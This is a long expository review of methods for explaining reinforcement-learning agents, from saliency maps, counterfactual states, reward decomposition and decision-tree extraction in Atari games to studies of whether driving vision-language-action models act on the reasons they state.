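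**The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers tried resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down. Performance fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but saliency on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and in object saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, but its own table has three of the four as significant. They are still weak.)

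Tests gave little support to the impression that nearby enemies in Amidar were more salient, as one would expect if the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of play, object saliency had no consistent relation to an enemy's distance. In saliency maps made by blurring, all five enemies tended weakly to be more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, this tendency disappeared for four of them and was very weak for the fifth.

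These tests are stronger evidence against the inferences drawn from saliency maps than against the strategies themselves. In the tunnel and enemy cases, Atrey and colleagues measured whether saliency changed, not whether the agent stopped aiming at the tunnel or avoiding enemies. An agent might avoid a close enemy even if its saliency map did not change with the enemy's distance. In the score case they also measured behaviour, and the map was partly right, because the score was salient and tampering with it harmed the agent's performance. But the map did not show what the agent used the score for, or which kinds of tampering would do the most damage.

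### Correct about sensitivity, wrong about strategy

An accurate saliency map can still support a false explanation, because very different policies can produce the same map. Imagine one Breakout policy that aims at any gap in the bricks, and another that moves the paddle left whenever the bricks in the top left corner are missing. When the gap is in that corner, blurring it may change both policies' action scores by the same amount. To tell the policies apart, you have to move the gap. The same problem arose with the robot that dropped the soup can, and moving the basket resolved it.

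The formula also discards the sign of the change by squaring it, so a ghost can be equally salient to an agent that flees from it and one that chases it. If two cues each suffice for the same action, blurring either one alone has no effect, so a map made by blurring one cue at a time marks neither.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the criticism by combining maps with tests of behaviour. They add up the saliency within each object, average it over 50 scenes, and follow the totals through training. In Breakout, agents trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, came to place about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. For two other algorithms, A2C and PPO, the figure was about 20%. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

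Δr = (reward after the change − original reward) / original reward

Δr approached −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, both of which had little saliency, did not measurably affect any agent.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The agents' saliency maps still marked this ball as somewhat salient. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it mostly went for the rewarded one, which was also more salient, but sometimes played the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. This pattern and the one in Breakout also appeared with three other saliency methods.

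These results show that saliency can predict which changes will disrupt an agent. They do not support the more ambitious interpretations, such as "this agent aims at tunnels", which claims much more than "this agent depends on the look of the bricks". Because the averages describe an agent's general habits, they also cannot explain one particular move. Beylier and colleagues say that saliency alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature. Atrey and colleagues similarly recommended using the map to find a hypothesis and then testing it.

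Researchers still use the older gradient maps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes separate maps for policy and value in agents that play the game Starpilot. For one type of network, the share of the image below a saliency threshold grew from about 0.72 to 0.82 as image resolution rose from 64 to 112 pixels a side. The paper describes this network as concentrating on its own ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. The maps are reasonable evidence that sensitivity became more concentrated, but finding out how the agent responds to an enemy would require moving the enemy and observing what the agent does.

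### The smallest change that alters the action

Atrey and colleagues chose their edits by hand. A counterfactual state comes from a search for the edit that matters. Given a state s and an alternative action a′, the task is to find

the state s′ closest to s for which policy(s′) = a′

In an example from Huber, Demmler and colleagues, Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to find the path. If Pacman takes that path once the ghost is removed, the agent was avoiding the ghost. A saliency map might also have marked the ghost, but it would not have shown which way Pacman would go without the ghost there.

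Searching directly over pixels is difficult because meaningless speckles can change a network's output. Researchers therefore train a second network to draw plausible game screens. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for agents that see images. The system compresses a screen into a code that holds as little information as possible about the agent's action. A generator learns to redraw the screen from this code and the agent's action probabilities. Changing the probabilities then changes the screen it draws.

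The generator is not directly trained to produce screens on which the agent chooses the new action. Huber shows a case in which the generator was supposed to change the screen so that Pacman would go up instead of down, but it deleted Pacman from the maze. This is possibly because the code excludes information about the action, and no action matters on a screen without Pacman.

*GANterfactual-RL* treats the task as translation between groups of images, like turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. It sorts screens by the action the agent takes in them and trains a generator to move a screen from one group to another. The training has three aims:

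- the new screen should look like a real one
- a separate network, trained to predict the agent's actions, should assign the new screen to the intended action
- translating the screen back should restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes

The separate network only approximates the agent, so checking the result still requires showing the new screen to the agent itself. This simple check gives counterfactual states an advantage over saliency maps, because each state implies a prediction about the agent that is either true or false.

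Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. If the measure counts changed pixels, deleting a pellet is a smaller change than moving a ghost, even if a player would ask about the ghost's position. There may also be several equally small changes that point to different reasons. The Pacman agents receive the last four frames, so an edit has to be consistent across all of them. An agent with a longer memory might still respond to a ghost that the edit had removed.

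A counterfactual state might show that the car that slowed would have kept its speed without a certain roadside sign. This would rule out a fault unrelated to the sign, but it would not explain why the sign mattered. The car could have predicted a penalty for speeding, or only learned to associate signs of that shape with braking.

### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition deals with the expected consequences. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the fact that designers often build a reward by adding up several types, such as progress and a penalty for crashing. An agent normally learns from the total alone. If it learns a separate Q-value for each type c, they add up to the usual one:

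Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Subtracting the values of one action from those of another shows what the agent expects to gain and lose by its choice. Here is a made-up example for a car that brakes when it could have kept its speed:

| Reward type | Brake | Keep speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −1 | −10 | +9 |
| Traffic rules | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Fuel | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Progress | 8 | 18 | −10 |
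| Comfort | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | +3 |

With many reward types, such a table becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of braking add up to 11. Fewer collisions are worth only 9, but adding the traffic rules brings the total to 13, which exceeds 11. The explanation also contains the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every listed advantage is necessary. Lost progress is sufficient by itself, because its 10 points exceed the 9 that would remain without the traffic rules. In words, the car braked because it predicted that braking would lead to fewer collisions and violations, although it would also make less progress.

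The agent compares these very totals when it chooses, so the explanation is faithful to that comparison. Whether the separate values describe what the agent will really do depends on how it learned them. An earlier method, HRA, updates each type as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that type alone. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, all types use the action with the best total:

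- HRA: Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ × max over a′ of Q_c(s′, a′)
- recommended: Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ has the highest total in s′

The recommended rule provably converges to the correct values for each type of reward when the agent stores its values in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. It did this because taking the treasure would end the game, while its values made any other move seem to leave both the treasure and some gold available. The estimate for each reward assumed that the agent would go for that reward next, but the agent went for neither.

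Decomposition can also expose a problem in an agent that performs well. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, designers add "shaping" rewards, such as a reward for low speed, to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards largely determined the agent's choices even close to the ground, where the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended decomposition to a broad class of actor-critic agents. In these agents, the separate values come from the critic, so they explain an action less directly than they do in an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value.

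A table of rewards leaves out perception. If the car expects a collision because it has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian, the collision row will correctly favour braking without showing the mistake. The table also leaves out timing, since the same total could come from a small penalty now or a large one later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by the outcomes expected at each future step. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits an agent's reward estimate by when the reward is expected and measures how much each input feature affects the estimate for each time. For the car, this could link a patch of shadow to a penalty expected two seconds later.

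Such methods need an agent that estimates rewards. A robot policy trained purely by imitation, like the one that dropped the soup can, has no such estimates to split. Its builders can still compute saliency maps or look for counterfactual states, but the policy does not calculate the expected benefit of releasing the can.

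## Explaining an agent's behaviour in general

To predict when a car will slow down, its passengers need a global explanation, such as "it slows for any round sign with a red border, even one printed on the back of a lorry", rather than an explanation of why it slowed down once. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, so researchers have to simplify. Some train a simpler, readable policy to imitate the agent. Others pick out a few revealing moments from its behaviour. Researchers can also build the agent so that it has to use concepts people can name to make its decisions.

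### Imitation by a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the game Pong, "Is the ball above the paddle?" might lead to "Is it moving towards the paddle?" and then to "move up". A person can follow any branch by hand, and software can check all of them.

The obvious way to get such a tree is to record the agent's play and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. Like a driver trained on recordings, though, such a tree has nothing to imitate once it strays from them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this with an algorithm called VIPER, which lets the tree play and looks up what the original network would have done:

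1. Let the network play, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a sample of the records in which costly states appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree play. Label every state it reaches with the action the network would take there, and add these to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

The sampling weight in step 2 comes from the network's own estimates of future reward:

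weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) of any action a)

The weight is the difference between the network's estimated values (Q-values) for the best and worst possible moves. While the ball is at the far end of the court, every move is worth about the same, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses the point, so the weight is high. If the network has no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability it gives each action.

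In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points) that matched the network's perfect score of 21. An older algorithm that also lets the tree play but doesn't weight its training examples needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

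A tree of 9,757 nodes is too large for anyone to take in as a whole, although each branch is readable. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can verify them, and size matters less for that purpose. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Trees may not suit some agents. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs badly when a tree can only approximate the agent badly.

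### When 99% agreement is not enough

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the imitation picks the same action as the agent. Bastani and colleagues prove that this measure can be badly misleading, using an example much like the one below.

An imitation of an agent can match almost all of its choices and still leave out the reason for them. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, where a trapdoor just before the left end is worth 100 points, the right end is worth 99 and the left end is worth nothing. The agent walks left to reach the trapdoor and takes it. An imitation that always goes left matches the agent's choice at every step but one, but it walks past the trapdoor and scores 0. Another that always goes right scores 99, even though it disagrees with the agent almost everywhere. In a long enough corridor, the first imitation's agreement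 with the agent can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

A better measure counts what each disagreement costs:

cost in state s = V(s) − Q(s, the tree's action)

Bastani and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return between the network and the tree equals the average loss over the states the tree visits, multiplied by the number of steps. A tree with a low average loss therefore plays nearly as well as the network. It may still choose different moves, because when several actions are equally good, the loss is zero whichever one the tree picks. The Pong tree's score of 21 is evidence that it plays as well as the network, but only indirect evidence that it behaves similarly.

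Averages also give little weight to rare behaviour, which may be the only behaviour people want explained. If a car brakes for a certain kind of shadow once in 10,000 decisions, a tree that leaves out this braking can still match the car's decisions 99.99% of the time.

Another experiment by Bastani and colleagues shows that an imitation can behave differently from the network it copies. They trained a network on a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes from it. Both played perfectly in tests. But verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball, though the network did not fail from there. The researchers added one rule at the top of the tree, and the software then proved that the tree never loses.

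This is an excellent result for an engineer who plans to run the tree in place of the network, but a warning for anyone using the tree to explain the network, because the flaw was in the tree and the proof does not cover the network. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws.

### A tree that reads objects and an agent that sees pixels

Questions about single pixels would make an unreadable tree, so the tree needs named quantities. The Pong network received images. The tree received the position and velocity of the ball, along with the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's own paddle. With e for whatever extracts these numbers from the image:

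- agent's action = d(p(image))
- tree's action = tree(e(image))

The tree imitates the combined result of p and d, but its information comes from a different perception component, e. Suppose that p mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and e does not. The tree's training data then includes a car braking on an empty road. Training may treat the braking as noise, or link it to something else on the list, such as a parked van nearby. In either case, the resulting tree would not reveal p's mistake.

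The choice of quantities also limits which reasons can appear in a tree. The list for Pong left out the opponent's paddle, which is an important omission.

### Building the agent around concepts

The gap between agent and imitation disappears if the readable model is the agent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari players this way. A concept bottleneck is a layer through which all information must pass in the form of named quantities. Their agents have two in a row:

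action = tree(relations(objects(images)))

An extractor lists the objects in the last few frames with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A decision tree uses these values to choose the action. VIPER builds the tree from a small neural network already trained to choose actions. In a skiing game, for example, one agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

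The tree for Pong showed, unexpectedly, that the agent placed its paddle according to the vertical distance to the *opponent's* paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue. This is a shortcut, like relying on the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

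Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the concept agents and conventional networks that had learned from pixels. Saliency maps of the conventional networks had marked the ball and both paddles, which seem sensible things to attend to in Pong. The maps may have correctly shown what the networks were sensitive to, but they did not show that the agents needed to see the opponent's paddle.

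The result is firmer for the concept agents than for the conventional ones. A screen with no opponent never occurred in training, so it might have disrupted the networks in other ways too. In the concept agents, the dependence on the opponent is directly visible in the tree, and the researchers could remove it. They deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which played well with or without a visible opponent.

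An extracted tree like the one Bastani and colleagues made for Pong could not have exposed the shortcut. That tree had no access to the opponent's paddle, so it had to explain every move by the ball and the player's own paddle. It imitated a deep Q-network, a type of agent whose performance also collapsed when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent. They did not test that network, but it may well have followed the opponent's paddle while the tree, which scored perfectly, followed the ball.

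### The price of readable concepts

On nine Atari games, the concept agents did at least about as well as conventional networks, and slightly better on five. The comparison favoured the concept agents, so these scores only suggest that an agent can be made readable without losing performance. The concept agents' extractor read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, while the networks worked from pixels. The researchers also removed concepts they considered unimportant and gave some agents extra rewards. In the skiing game, the agents reached human scores only with these rewards, and without them both kinds of agent did worse than random play.

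To imitate a weaker extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss 5% of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. Agents learned roughly as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used a neural network to choose actions, so the test does not show how such errors would affect an agent that uses a tree. Trees are less flexible in at least one way, because a neural network can work out distances for itself. Without the ready-made relations, the tree agents got worse on six games and the neural ones on only one.

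Someone also has to know which concepts the task needs. In Ms. Pac-Man the player moves through a maze, and a list of objects does not describe its walls. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier design that also passes unlabelled information to the part that chooses the action. This helps when the list is incomplete, but then the named concepts may no longer account for the decision.

None of this explains perception. If the extractor puts the ball in the wrong place, the tree does not show why, just as Uber's records did not show why the car detected a "bicycle". Delfosse and colleagues assume a working extractor and leave building one to other research. That assumption is easy to satisfy in Atari, but for a robot in a kitchen, building the extractor may be most of the work.

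### Highlights

People often judge a footballer from a short video of key moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, do something similar for agents, except that failures should appear in the video along with successes. Their algorithm gives each state an importance score:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A state is important if the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return. Here are some invented values for a car:

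| Moment | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty motorway | Keep speed: 50 | Brake: 47 | 3 |
| Exit for the destination | Take it: 50 | Drive past: 30 | 20 |
| Pedestrian steps out | Brake: 45 | Keep speed: −100 | 145 |

A two-clip video would show the pedestrian and the exit, although the car spends most of its time on empty motorway. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips, replacing the least important clip whenever a more important state came up. Each clip had 40 steps, including ten after the important state so that viewers could see what happened next.

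The five most important moments may all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the collection, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Later researchers still compare their methods with the original. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, uses it as the baseline in a user study.

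The score depends on the value of the worst action, which an agent may have rarely tried. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Atari Pac-Man in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* and found that two of their three agents avoided some of the nine possible actions, so the estimates for those actions might be arbitrarily low. They therefore subtracted the second-best value instead of the worst. But if "left" and "up-left" are equally safe and the other seven moves are fatal, the gap is zero and the moment is left out of the video.

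A more serious limitation is that importance depends on the agent's own estimates. If the car's perception component misses the pedestrian, braking and keeping speed look about equally good to the agent, and the moment scores no higher than a stretch of empty motorway, so the video would leave out the failure a buyer most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that agents that perform poorly may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

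Videos can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the moments both rate as important and still differ greatly in overall ability. Viewers cannot tell from five clips how often such moments occur, and the clips show only states that arose in the simulations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead generates states in which the agent rates a chosen action highly, so that a person can check whether the action makes sense there.

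### Can viewers pick the better agent?

Someone who understands an agent should be able to judge whether it is good enough for a job, describe its strategy, or predict its next action. People may feel satisfied with an explanation without being able to do any of these. Experiments have measured these three abilities and satisfaction, and the results differ.

To test people's judgement, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people recruited online watched videos of two players at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the games, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The early clips misled people most in the comparison that should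 have been easiest, probably because the best player took more risks at the start and viewers thought it reckless.

In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV again raised the odds of a correct choice, but only for the two players closest in skill. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short video don't realise what is missing from it.

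*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related study in which people saw a policy's critical states, where one action was worth much more than the others. They then said whether they trusted the policy and when they would take over from it. Seeing these states helped them match their trust to the policy's performance.

Huber and colleagues asked whether saliency maps add anything to the clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One was trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants saw either randomly chosen clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a green saliency map overlaid. The participants described each agent's strategy, chose up to three objects that mattered most to it, and then picked the better player from each pair of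 agents.

| Clips shown | Better player chosen | Score for naming objects | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random, with saliency | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

The object score adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. The satisfaction ratings are for the tasks about strategy. Choosing better clips significantly improved both the score and the ratings, with or without saliency maps. It also improved people's choice of player, but that gain was significant only without the maps. People were not significantly more satisfied with the better clips in that task, even though the clips had helped them.

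Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure. With random clips, the object score fell by half, but the tests checked only for improvements, so they do not show that the maps did harm. Most participants never mentioned the green areas when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent with widely spread attention was good because it considered everything, when it had not yet learned what was important.

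The most promising result for the saliency maps was in the written descriptions. Among participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average description score was 2.13 with the maps and 1.50 without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.088). Most of the difference came from people who wrote that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. The marking scheme counted this as correct for all three agents, but the maps also highlighted that area in green. Participants may have understood the agents better, or they may have just described the highlighting.

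These maps may also have been a poor choice. Huber and colleagues checked them by randomising the network's layers and found that the maps depended on what the network had learned but hardly differed between actions, so they cannot do much to explain why Pac-Man went left rather than right.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to predict an agent's decisions as well as describe how it made them. They built a small strategy game in which the agent attacks an object in one of four quadrants of a map. The 124 participants, none with a background in AI, worked through 14 decisions, predicting each target before seeing what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, and one saw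 both. All participants gave their descriptions at the end.

The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. When the groups were pooled, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who did not, and saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086). But a quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, which is close to what the bars display. Of the 46 people who said this, 36 had seen the bars.

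A subtler finding is harder to dismiss as repetition. The agent estimated large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it attacked enemies. It had learned these estimates during training, when its random exploratory moves sometimes hit friendly forts, but it no longer made such moves after training. The eight participants who noticed this misplaced caution had all seen the reward bars. Participants who had seen saliency maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying.

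No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, and no explanation helped consistently. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were already right. For two others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. For three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. People without explanations could guess that from a simple rule, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen.

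More explanation also took more effort. Participants with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those with saliency maps alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, records 17 occasions when a participant with both explanations ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups together. The time limits may have made the combined explanation look worse than it would without them.

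Anderson and colleagues selected which of the agent's choices to use in this experiment, so that they would be varied and comparable. Huber and colleagues argue that every study of local explanations makes such a selection, and that the selection may affect what people learn as much as the explanations do. Their own results support this, since changing the clips had a much clearer effect than adding the maps.

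*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a more recent study, reports more encouraging results on prediction. It deals with teams of agents that each act on their own policy. To explain why a task did not happen, it showed people a map on which the task had failed and the conditions that were not met. They then predicted what would happen on a new map. They answered more questions correctly than people who saw explanations from a baseline method, and rated the explanations more highly. This does not directly contradict Anderson and colleagues, whose comparison group saw no explanation. The type of explanation may matter too, because people can apply a list of conditions directly to the next map, whereas with a bar chart or a saliency map they have to work out the rule themselves.

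*CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents through a learned model of how readable variables affect one another. The experts who tried it found it useful for interpreting the agents' strategies, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison. Like the concept agents, the method needs an expert to specify the readable variables first.

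## Whether the reasons an agent states are the ones it acts on

Some agents explain every action in ordinary words. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from Nvidia, writes a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" and then outputs a path for the next few seconds. The explanation is easy to read, and a supervisor could use it to spot a mistake before the car moves.

The reason a driving model states for its path is only a candidate explanation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, separate two requirements. The path should depend on the stated reason, and the stated reason should depend on the scene. Either requirement can fail alone. A car may report a real truck but steer right for some other reason, or it may steer right because of a sentence about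 a truck that does not exist. In a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving systems, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, warn that the text may be a rationalisation after the fact if a separate planner produces the path.

### What a faithful reason has to do

A causal condition for faithful text comes from Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Their planner writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and the name of a manoeuvre (z₃), such as "lane keeping". Then it outputs a path, a. With o for the observation, the intended order of influence is:

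o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

The condition concerns what happens when someone overwrites step k with different text, z′, which the notation writes as do(zₖ = z′):

P(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of P(a | z₃) over the later steps that z′ leads to

The left side is the agent's behaviour in this scene after the change. The observation and the earlier steps do not appear on the right side, so they cannot affect the path in any other way. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right regardless of what it sees.

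A usable car could not plan its path from its stated reason alone, because "turn right" does not give the shape of the junction. The car must also use its cameras. A more realistic requirement is that changing the stated reason changes the path as the new words imply.

Overwriting text is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues check consistency instead. They compare five pairs of items, such as the image with the description and the justification with the path, and a run passes only if the items in every pair agree. They prove that a faithful agent always passes if the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the words have their usual meaning. An agent that turned left whenever its text was "turn right" would depend on its text and still fail.

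Agreement between an agent's explanation and its action does not prove that the explanation is faithful. A car may brake for a red light through one route in the network while another route produces the words "stopping for the red light". The text and the action then always agree because the red light causes both, even if the text has no influence on the brakes.

ORION, another driving model, comes close to this case. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that its stated intentions to speed up or slow down usually matched what it did in the driving simulator CARLA, including 96.5% of its statements about accelerating at low speeds. The researchers then replaced its text with text it had written when braking, which shortened its predicted path for the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating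 the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affected the path, but its meaning seems to have mattered little. Manalu and colleagues note that ORION's planner takes an internal planning token as input, not the written text.

### Training without reasons

One way to test whether reasoning matters is to train agents without it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a set of about 50,000 driving examples. Each had camera images, a written explanation, the path a human driver took, and "textual priors", meaning the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal given as text. They trained versions of one model with different parts missing and scored the paths over three seconds. The open-loop score measures how closely the path matches the human driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how well the agent drives in a simulation.

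| What the agent had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, priors without recent positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made no difference, nor did leaving out both the reasoning and the images. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not help produce the plan. Further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths did not change this.

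The table compares different networks, so it shows that an agent can learn to score well without reasoning. An agent that does write reasons might still use them. Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for this limitation, but a later version includes a more direct test. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the trained agent's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the agent continue. Its open-loop score was 92.39, almost the same as before.

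A larger problem is that an agent without camera input did as well as one with it. Recent motion already predicts most of the motion over the next three seconds, so reasoning about what the cameras show can hardly improve the score on such a test. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the benchmark. Their agents had learned a shortcut much like that of the imitation policies that repeat their last action.

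In another experiment, which does not depend on scores, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, without changing the images. The planned path switched sides. In every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction, which was correct for the scene but no longer matched the planned path.

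### Editing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four models that other teams had already trained: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1. They fed the edited text back in, kept everything else the same, and let each model compute a new path. They used five edits:

- *delete* the text
- replace it with meaningless *filler* of the same length
- *swap* in the decision from another scene
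- introduce a *mistake*, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" and moving the truck to the other side
- *negate* the decision, for example by changing a stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the path is clear

Any change of wording may shift the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

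effect of an edit = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

The distance is the average gap between matching points on the two paths. The scale for each model is how far its path moved when the cameras were blanked. All figures are in metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two sets of driving scenes.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
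|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded most when the text was missing or meaningless, and much less when it gave a different decision. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three content changes. Its largest response, to the mistake, was 19.46% of its response to blank cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled.

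That percentage understates the effect, because blanking the cameras removes the road, the signs and all the other traffic, which is more information than any single sentence contains. The mistake moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, more than half the width of a typical lane.

Removing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning altogether moved its path hardly any more than rewording it did, which counts more heavily against the text as an explanation. A different reason could divert the car, but without any stated reason it would mostly have gone the same way. The camera images were apparently enough to produce the path, and the text usually agreed with them.

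### Left, right and nudges

The distances in the table don't show direction, so a car that swerved left when its text changed to "nudge right" would also show a large effect. Manalu and colleagues therefore checked unedited runs in which the text specified left or right to see which side of the car's starting line the path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
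|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
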